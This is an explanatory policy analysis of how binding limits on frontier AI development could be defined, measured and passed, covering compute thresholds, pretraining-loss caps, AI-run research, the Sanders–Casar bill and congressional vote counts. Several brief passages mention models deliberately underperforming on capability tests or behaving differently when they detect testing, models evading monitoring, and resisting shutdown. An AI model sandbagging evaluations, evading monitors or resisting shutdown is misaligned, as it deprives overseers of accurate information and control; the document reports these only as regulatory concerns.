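# What it would take to enact binding limits on AI development, and who could do it

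## What a binding limit on AI is and what it depends on

A binding limit on AI is a legal restriction on building or releasing AI systems, enforced by a penalty or by a public authority's power to stop the activity. Many governments already restrict new medicines this way, and a company that sells an unapproved drug breaks the law even if the drug works well. As of December 2026, the debate is over whether to do something similar for frontier models, the AI models that are among the most capable at a given time.

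People who want limits on AI worry about misuse (an AI system helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon), loss of control over AI systems, and wide social damage such as mass job losses. The 2026 International AI Safety Report groups the risks in roughly this way, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a paper from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress. Opponents say limits would slow a useful technology, let foreign rivals take the lead and give governments too much power over AI companies.

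Very few organizations can build a frontier model. The Center for American Progress puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead, with Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also developing such models in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. The think tank Chatham House finds the same concentration among suppliers of chips and computing. A US federal law therefore reaches the leading developers directly. Most other governments can only set terms for what those developers sell on their territory, as the European Union does through its AI Act. Together, the United States and China could restrict most frontier development, and no other group of countries could do so without at least one of them.

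### A limit is different from a promise

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their AI tools from hacking into other systems (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). Trump called the agreement "almost like a constitution." In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews.

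All of this is a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise by a company or state that no court or authority can enforce. A signatory that hasn't hired an auditor by January 1 owes no fine and can keep releasing models. The promise may still do some good, since breaking it would embarrass the signatory and might annoy a president who has other ways to hurt a company.

Those other ways blur the line between voluntary and binding limits. On June 2, 2026, the White House issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that invited developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Participation was explicitly voluntary. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a federal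 ban on foreigners using Fable, but according to the Center for American Progress, the public lost access to both models in practice. On June 26, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small preview at the government's request, and it waited for approval before the full launch.

The think tank calls the result a licensing system in all but name, which seems right as a description of how companies now behave. But only the export controls were a binding limit in the sense used here. The rest depends on what one administration wants in a given month, and a company under informal pressure has no published standard to meet and no formal decision to appeal.

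### Four kinds of limit

Limits on AI vary widely in severity. The mildest require disclosure, as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act does. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines that act's implementation. Pre-release approval is stricter, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would bar developers from releasing a model until a public body has examined and approved it. A cap on the scale or pace of development goes further still. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft SAFE AI Act would let a federal testing office enforce limits on how fast capabilities, or the inputs to development, may grow. The most severe limit is an outright ban, as in the bill against superintelligent AI that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar are promoting. The worst offenders could get 20 years in prison under that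 bill, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026).

The limits on this scale differ in when they let the state intervene. A disclosure duty leaves every decision to the company, which only has to report truthfully what it decided. Pre-release approval gives the state control over release but not training, so a company could build a dangerous model and use it internally for months without asking anyone. That gap matters if the worry is losing control of a system or having it stolen, because both can happen before release. A cap applies during development, and a ban forbids the development itself.

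Disclosure is the kind of limit that American states have enacted. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois each have on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The stricter American examples above are all bills or drafts.

### Six requirements, and what fails without each

In its simplest form, pre-release approval would bar companies from releasing a frontier model until a public body has examined and approved it. To work, the rule needs a definition of "frontier model" based on things officials can measure, legal authority, enough political support to pass, a body able to inspect models, a credible penalty, and some assurance that rivals abroad will not undercut it.

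Without a measurable definition of the models a rule covers, a company cannot tell whether its next model is covered, and a regulator cannot prove that the last one was. "Among the most capable" is too vague, because a model that qualifies in January may no longer stand out by December. The June order dealt with this by setting up a classified benchmark of hacking ability and letting the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), sees that benchmark as a basis for a workable mandatory system. It may be, but the government has not published the resulting framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists the models it covers among the things outsiders do not know. Secrecy is tolerable in a voluntary scheme, where a developer can ask whether a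 model is covered. It is harder to justify when violations are punished, because people need to be able to find out what the rule is before they break it.

A binding rule needs legal authority to survive a lawsuit. A president who ordered companies to wait for approval would need a statute authorizing the requirement, either an existing one or a new one from Congress. Without one, Just Security argues, courts would block the requirement immediately. The June order avoids this problem by stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

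Without political support, a proposed rule is weakened before anyone signs it. In the spring of 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models in much the same way that drugs are approved. The technology industry and other parts of the White House pushed back, as CSIS recounts in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. A draft order then reportedly called for developers to voluntarily share models for up to 90 days, and the signed version reduced this to 30.

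If the rule passes but the approving body lacks the staff and computers to test a frontier model, it can either approve whatever the company sends, which makes the examination a formality, or delay approvals while it learns how to test models, which soon erodes support for the rule. Chatham House finds that regulators mostly rely on developers' own reports or on access that developers choose to grant. In 2023, Britain announced its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, with £100 million in funding over two years. According to Chatham House, major private labs spend more than that in a week.

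Penalties have to be large relative to what a company gains by ignoring the rule. In a hypothetical case where releasing a model a month early is worth $500 million and the company has a 50% chance of having to pay a $100 million fine, breaking the law costs $50 million on average, a tenth of what the company gains. A bigger fine would help, as would the power to take the model off the market, which would remove the gain. The June export controls showed how quickly a government can do that.

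If American companies must wait for approval and Chinese companies don't, the rule may shift customers and influence abroad without making anyone safer. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that Trump reportedly pulled the earlier draft order on May 21 because he thought it would hinder American companies competing with Chinese models. How much this concern should count depends on the limit. A 30-day wait would matter little to a developer whose nearest foreign competitor is many months behind, but a cap on development could let that competitor overtake it. Reassuring the parties to an agreement would require verification, meaning checks on whether each is keeping it, but Chatham House judges that China cannot accept checks that open confidential models to outsiders.

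A rule that meets all six requirements may still be a bad idea. The James Madison Institute objects that an administration that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, at first on safety and later on what the models may say. It points to China, where the government already decides which AI products citizens can use. The Center for American Progress, from the other side of American politics, imagines an administration giving one party's national committee early access before an election and denying it to the other's. The objection gets stronger as the rule gets more effective, because officials have much more to gain from abusing an approval power that carries real penalties. Published criteria and a right to appeal to a court would reduce the danger, but they would also slow decisions.

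### Why blocking is easier than passing

Political support is harder to get than a majority in a poll would suggest, because a measure has to get through a series of veto points, stages at which one person or body can block it. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines veto players as the individual or collective decision-makers who must agree before the status quo can change. In the United States, they are the House, the Senate and the president, although a two-thirds vote in each chamber can override a presidential veto.

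The theory's main result is that change gets harder as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move apart. A made-up example shows why. AI policy runs on a scale from 0 (no restriction) to 10 (a total ban), and current law is at 2. Each player accepts any proposal that is closer to its ideal than current law is.

| Player | Ideal policy | Would accept |
|---|---|---|
| House | 7 | anything above 2 |
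| Senate | 5 | between 2 and 8 |
| President | 3 | between 2 and 4 |

Only proposals between 2 and 4 can pass, so the least enthusiastic player sets the ceiling, and the House's preference for 7 doesn't raise it. If the president were replaced by one whose ideal is 6, the ceiling would rise to 8, even though the number of players stayed the same. Adding a player at 4 to the original three would change nothing, because anything that satisfies both the House and the president also satisfies this player. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed." But if the added player were at 1, and so wanted less restriction than the law already imposes, no stricter law could pass.

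Passing a bill in the Senate is harder than the table suggests. Ending a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a bill by prolonging debate, takes 60 of 100 votes, so passage depends on the sixtieth most favorable senator rather than the median one. Tsebelis uses this to explain a puzzling finding by another political scientist, David Mayhew, that Congress passes about as many significant laws when the parties share power as when one party holds the presidency and both chambers. His explanation is that the parties share power even in the second case, because the minority can nearly always block a bill in the Senate.

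Treaties are even harder to enact, because under a consensus rule any government can veto them. Changing the voting rule can help a lot. European governments once made decisions in the Council of Ministers by unanimity. After the Single European Act introduced qualified majority voting in 1987, they passed hundreds of measures and completed the single market within five years.

Veto players would also protect an AI limit once it was enacted, just as they now protect the absence of one. An executive order lacks that protection. Early in his second term, Trump revoked President Joe Biden's order on AI. Tsebelis also expects officials and judges to act where legislatures cannot produce change. The use of export controls on Anthropic in June, without a new law from Congress, looks like an example.

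### How the odds combine

Several requirements can be unlikely to all be met even when each one is fairly likely. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a legislature has settled the definition and each of the five remaining requirements has a 60% chance of being met, independently of the others. The chance of meeting all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Making one of them certain raises it only to about 13%.

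That calculation is weak because it assumes the five requirements are independent. Suppose instead that they all depend on an event that has an even chance of happening. Each requirement has a 90% chance of being met if the event happens and a 30% chance if it does not. Each still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance of meeting all five is now about 30%, nearly four times what it would be if they were independent. In principle, the chance of meeting five requirements that each have a 60% chance can be anywhere from zero to 60%, depending on how they are correlated.

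The definition of a dangerous model, the legal authority to limit it and the politics do seem to move together. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. By mid-June an administration hostile to AI regulation had ordered a benchmark for dangerous models, asked for early access to them and found a legal power it was willing to use against two of them. One announcement had shifted all three within about ten weeks, and a serious accident might shift them further. They can also move in opposite directions. If the alarming model came from a Chinese laboratory, American voters might want stricter rules just when their government felt least able to trust a rival to follow them.

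## Writing a limit that can be measured

Lawmakers could limit the training compute behind a model, what the model can do in tests, or the pace at which AI systems take over AI research. The laws already in force use compute because it is by far the easiest to count, but it is an increasingly poor proxy for what a model can do.

### Training compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, using a rule of thumb:

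operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these "active" parameters count toward the total. Training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

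Officials can check a company's figure against its hardware. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 20,000 H100s would need about 174 days to train the example model. That many chips are hard to hide from the electricity supplier.

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and the EU AI Act set compute thresholds. So does *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

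| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What follows above it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 10^26 | Disclosure duties | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | A presumption of "systemic risk," with duties to test the model, reduce risks and report incidents | The European Commission |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring of the training run | A council led by the United States and China |
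| MIRI draft treaty | 10^24 | Prohibition | The same council |

The example model's training compute is 1.2 times California's threshold, 12 times Europe's and 120 times the level at which the treaty would prohibit training. Under both enacted laws, the developer calculates this figure.

The simplest way around a threshold is to stop just short of it. If the developer of the example model cut its training data from 20 trillion tokens to 16.6 trillion, the total operations would fall just under 10^26, probably with little loss of capability. A developer can also shift operations to work that the law doesn't count. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (a later stage of training, in which a model improves by trial and reward), but it does not mention the operations another model uses to write training data, which the EU act's recitals do include. Neither law counts the computing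 a finished model uses to produce longer reasoning before it answers, which can improve its performance without more training.

Thresholds also become less effective even when nobody is trying to evade them, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. If that continues, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10^24, in two years. It would fall below the EU threshold after about 15 months and below the treaty's prohibition after about two and a half years. These results depend heavily on the rate. At threefold a year, the capability would take 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years, and at tenfold it would take 10^24.

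Whether decay is a problem depends on what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to catch models that can do a particular dangerous thing has to fall as efficiency improves. If the aim is only to catch the few leading developers, the threshold might have to rise, since companies keep buying more chips. Scher and colleagues have the first aim. They accept that models trained at a fixed threshold will keep getting more capable, so their treaty lets the parties adjust the thresholds and also restricts research into better algorithms.

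Some of the best models may already be below the limit. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so the figure comes from the developer. Anthropic has clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to that post points out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

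If Anthropic has trained even one model above 10^26, SB 53 still covers the company. But the act requires disclosures at release only for models over the threshold, so a Claude model that advanced the frontier with less compute could be exempt from them. backslashN concludes that the figures are bad news for any international agreement that relies on watching large computing clusters. That seems right for a rule about single training runs, but less clear for a rule about a company's total computing, which Kaplan still calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

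### Tested capability

A limit could instead be based on tests of what a model can do. Someone then has to choose the tests, run them and decide which score triggers the limit. At present the companies do much of this themselves, with some help from outside evaluators and AI safety institutes.

A regulator needs to know what a model can't do as well as what it can, but tests are getting worse at showing what models can't do. When a model scores near the top of a test, the result no longer sets an upper limit on its ability. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, describes this problem in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its tests of autonomous work, so the company's finding that its model could not replace junior researchers rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's own tests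 had the same problem. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes its main suite as close to saturated early in the year, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. A staff survey may be reasonable evidence for a company deciding what to do next, but a regulator could hardly use it to justify a fine.

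A developer that wants to stay under a capability limit can also train its model to do badly on the relevant test questions. The model may even do badly without anyone intending it, if it detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a measure that does not depend on a stock of hard questions. The measure is pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. At each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

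That number happens to fall inside the range that worries Pachocki. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test data (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He wants developers to agree on limits that none of them will cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches a concrete milestone. The proposal has some urgency because OpenAI's loss is falling faster than it used to. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since been falling by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

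Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections to using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift it by changing the mix of training data or the format of the evaluation. And a cap on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes the reply in Japanese, including the objections and the figures.

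The figures strongly support the first objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 scores 137 to o3's 149, even though its loss is much better (0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better). Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar point about OpenAI's whole series in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noting that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A loss cap set at GPT-4's level would have permitted most of the progress of those years.

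Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If one splits the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75, though neither model is better. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove the difference, provided that everyone used the same passage.

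Deliberate gaming is harder to deal with. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a capable model that its developer has trained never to produce the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur, so it would pass under any cap. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but probably not every subtler version of it. The three still favor the proposal, arguing that a flawed standard can be amended and that even a temporary slowdown provides more time. They worry more that companies would keep finding better algorithms that the cap stopped them from using, and that progress would then jump if the cap were lifted or broken.

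Kaplan wants several measures instead of a single number. According to oaoage, Anthropic intends to track overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and to share the data with OpenAI and others. For a voluntary arrangement, this is clearly better than tracking loss alone. A legislature would still have to decide what happens when the measures conflict, as loss and the capability index do for GPT-4.5 and o3.

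### Does superintelligence have a legal definition?

A statute can describe a forbidden capability in words instead of using a score. The Sanders–Casar bill does this, and the argument over the bill shows how hard such a description is to write. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as its sponsors summarize it, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit," abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks." It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

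The first definition sets a low bar. It does not specify which humans the system has to match, or in how many domains. Scher and colleagues reserve "superintelligence" for AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and treat human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence, as an earlier stage. On the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, OpenAI's president said that the company's new model might qualify as artificial general intelligence (Walker, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). If he was right, the bill would have outlawed a finished product. Ordinary usage doesn't settle the definition either, since the White House officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence" later that month (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026).

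The bill covers not only superintelligence but also any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic," meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six of these traits, the first of which is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that this would outlaw the AI that leading companies build today. The sponsors' own press release supports this, stating that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers, which is another listed trait. Casar has cited the bill as the model for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, but the bill never defines that term.

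Supporters have two possible replies. The first is to read "automate" narrowly, as taking over the whole research process, which no current system does. That reading is reasonable, and a court would not be bound by how a press release uses the word. But the clause also covers systems that "greatly accelerate" research, and METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI. A prosecutor could reasonably argue that a doubling meets that standard.

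The better reply is that covering today's systems is deliberate. The sponsors want to pause advanced development until a new agency has written rules, and the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company could make its models comply instead of destroying them. This answers the charge of careless drafting, but it doesn't resolve the problem with the wording on precursors. A company that stopped all training on the day the law took effect would still possess models with a forbidden trait. The sponsors' summary mentions resisting shutdown and unauthorized hacking as capabilities to remove, and those can at least be separated from the rest of what a model does. It is hard to see how a developer could remove the ability to speed up AI research without also removing the programming skill that customers pay for.

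Reason is right that the bill, as worded, would make existing products illegal. The reply comes close to conceding this, and the bill's sponsors think those products should be illegal. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes that outcome despite wanting an AI agency and accepting that a pause of several years may be needed. But the drafting would be a problem even for people who support the goal, because the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer would have to guess, at the risk of prison, whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence, a question on which experts disagree.

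MIRI's draft treaty avoids this problem by prohibiting training above a stated number of operations, and it mentions superintelligence only as the reason for the agreement. A developer can tell in advance whether it will comply, but the rule also covers harmless models.

### The pace of AI-run research

Casar's narrower idea, a ban on recursive self-improvement, needs a different kind of measurement. The *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute describes recursive self-improvement as the full automation of AI research, with no human intervention. A company could easily comply with a ban on that alone by keeping one person in the process. A useful limit has to apply earlier, which requires measuring how much of the research is automated.

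One measure a law could cap is the share of research that AI leads. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's figure that AI systems completed 26% of its research with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI has not given a percentage, but reported in September that its systems routinely finish research tasks that would take staff days. Anthropic's figure comes from ratings by its own models and depends on how the company divides research into pieces. AI's share would be higher if the company counted lines of code, since AI may write long programs that no human would have bothered with, and lower if it counted decisions about what to study. If a law capped the share at 30%, a company at 35% could get under the cap by having employees sign off on more of the AI's work, without changing the research.

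A limit could also apply to the speed of AI progress, for which Anthropic's safety policy already has a threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the test. Anthropic counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" when capabilities improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on METR's assessment of Anthropic, thinks the company already has.

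METR's best estimate is about a doubling, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives its range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. If the legal limit were twice the earlier rate, that range would include both compliance and a serious violation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

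Any rule about speed has a deeper problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does. On the index that Anthropic uses, nobody can show that going from 130 to 140 is as big an improvement as going from 140 to 150. A capability threshold can still work, because it only requires putting models in order. A rule that refers to progress being "twice as fast" would need an agreement to treat one index as the legal standard, whatever it really measures.

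The remaining option is to limit the resources that go into research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job its chips run, convert the hours into a common unit and sort the jobs by purpose. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In their illustration, an unrestricted company puts 66% of its computing into making models more capable, while a restricted one puts 20% into that and 51% into serving customers. The limit works the same way whether people or AI systems direct the research, so nobody has to determine which did.

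The sorting is the weak point, because a company could label capability research as safety work or run it on someone else's chips. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would fail against a company determined to evade it, but that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest counting doubtful cases as capability research, since wrongly restricting some harmless work does less damage than missing important capability research. Counting everything an AI company does would be the most robust definition, but they reject it because it would discourage safety research and leave the public with less access to the models.

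A percentage cap also needs a limit on total computing. A company that cut its research share from 66% to 20% and then increased its chips to 3.3 times as many would do as much capability research as before. Neither limit would cover research that needs little computing, such as thinking up better algorithms, though they would cover testing those algorithms at scale.

For now, the public sees any of these figures only when companies choose to release them. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls the releases "patchy." Anthropic plans to do somewhat better. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company commits to tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how it allocates computing, and says it will give outside evaluators about the same access as its internal risk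 teams. A legislature could turn these commitments into a reporting duty well before it agreed on any limit.

### A workable combination and who would update it

A law that used all three kinds of measure would probably start with the company instead of the model. It could cover any developer whose yearly computing for AI research exceeded a set amount, and apply to every model that developer trained, including those it kept for internal use. The main reason to do it this way is that, according to Kaplan's figures, a leading company can now train a leading model below the per-model threshold.

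For everyone else, a compute threshold could work as a presumption, as it does in the EU. A developer whose model exceeds the EU threshold can argue that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, and the Commission can also designate a model below it. This right to contest would matter more if the threshold fell as training became more efficient. Today's 10^26 would then drop to 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, which is less than the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues put those at about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24. Anyone can already download both models, and neither is near the frontier. If developers couldn't contest the presumption, regulators would end up devoting much of their effort to models like these.

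Limiting the pace of AI development would need its own rule, most plausibly an absolute cap on the computing power used for research, verified by audits. Measures of how much research AI leads and how much progress is accelerating are too uncertain to justify penalties, but they could trigger an inspection or a tighter cap.

Someone also has to keep the thresholds current, and existing laws handle this very differently. California's Department of Technology has to recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. With efficiency growing sixfold a year, a threshold will be off by a factor of 36 if the bill to update it takes two years. The European Commission can amend its threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. The closest American equivalent would be a statute in which Congress named the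 dangers, set an upper and a lower bound for each threshold, and let an agency move the number between them by regulation, subject to court review. The agency would need to replace its capability tests more often than it changed the thresholds. It could publish the abilities it tests for and the scores that trigger the rule, and keep only the questions secret.

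## Passing a law through the United States Congress

A limit on AI that applies across the United States and outlasts a single administration requires an act of Congress. The chances of passing one improved in November 2026, when Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate. But President Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and Democrats are well short of the votes to override a veto.

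### Where a bill can stop

A bill goes first to a committee, and most bills get no further because the chair never schedules a vote. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee oversees the Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A bill that puts AI oversight in that department needs the cooperation of the committee's chair. Bills on chip export controls usually go to the Banking Committee instead.

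The House can divide a bill among several committees, so how it is drafted affects how many committee chairs can hold it up. A bill that adds an office to the Commerce Department might go to one or two committees. The Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence would create a new cabinet department and new crimes, so the committees on government organization and criminal law would probably claim parts of it too.

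Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that he cancelled a markup (a committee session to amend and vote on a bill) planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. In late September he blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to models. Cruz will lose the chair in January, because the majority party chairs the committees, but he can still vote against ending debate.

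To pass the House, a bill needs a majority of the votes cast, which is 218 if all 435 members vote. The majority party's leaders decide which bills come up. Members can get around them with a discharge petition, which forces a vote once 218 members sign it, but members of the majority who sign publicly defy their leaders. The current Speaker, Republican Mike Johnson, gave AI bills little encouragement in September, telling reporters that consensus was "elusive" and that advances in the technology had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete, according to Duball.

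The Senate needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill and then a simple majority to pass it. Once both chambers have passed the same text, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If he does neither while Congress is in session, the bill becomes law without his signature. A president who disliked an AI bill but did not want to be blamed for blocking it might choose this option.

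The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but the committee work starts again.

### The vote count from January 2027

Democrats took both chambers from the Republicans on November 3 (Miller, 2026, *Democrats win control of Congress in 2026 midterm elections*). They will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, including two independents who caucus with them. The House figure is less certain. Stevenson, in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, cites an NBC News estimate of 259 Democrats to 176 Republicans, which would be the Democrats' largest House delegation since the 1990 elections.

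If every member votes and every Democrat supports a bill, it needs this many Republicans:

| What happens | Republican senators needed | Republican representatives needed |
|---|---|---|
| The president signs the bill or lets it become law | 4 of 44 | None |
| The same, after the Senate abolishes the filibuster | None | None |
| The president vetoes the bill, with or without a filibuster | 11 of 44 | 31 of 176 |

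Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. That would require votes from a quarter of the Senate's Republicans and more than a sixth of the House's.

The assumption that Democrats will vote together is optimistic. In the House, if the president would sign the bill, Democratic leaders could lose 41 of their members and still pass it. They have no such margin in the Senate, where they would need another Republican vote for each Democrat who votes against ending debate. Stevenson recalls that Democrats needed every member of their 60-vote coalition to advance the Affordable Care Act in 2009, and that President Bill Clinton's health care plan never reached a vote even though his party controlled Congress.

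The new members may not have won because of AI. PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) credits voters' frustration with Trump, but Sanders told CNN that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country," as quoted in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*. Both could be true, but a member who campaigned on AI has not necessarily agreed to any particular limit.

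The filibuster hardly affects the outcome if the president would veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators, more than the 60 needed to end debate, so the veto "absorbs" the filibuster in Tsebelis's sense. The filibuster can still spare the president from having to veto a popular bill. Without it, Democratic majorities in Congress could send Trump an AI bill with only their own votes and make him reject it publicly.

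A bill written to survive a veto has to be acceptable to at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House. Philip Wallach, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, told Newsweek that coalitions of this size no longer looked inconceivable. An override would still be unlikely by historical standards, since Congress has overridden fewer than one in ten vetoes.

Congress overrode Trump once in his first term, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, completing the override on January 1, 2021. He had vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it left in place a law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Republicans were therefore willing to defy him over a bill caught up in a dispute about technology, but Congress passes that bill every year, it authorizes spending in nearly every district, and Trump had less than three weeks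 left in office. A bill to create an AI regulator in 2027 would have neither advantage.

### The bills of 2026

The main proposals differ in how much they would restrict and in whom they would trust to do it.

| Proposal | Main limit | Enforcer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Federal safety standards, with possible caps on the pace of development | CAISI and the Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft in the House |
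| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Approval before release | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Introduced in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Trahan) | Government power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Revised, without its original Republican co-leader |
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | A duty to design against catastrophic risks, and government power to block unsafe models | Under negotiation | Talks stalled in late September |
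| AI Safety Board bill | 45 days of access to models | A new board | Cruz blocked it in late September |
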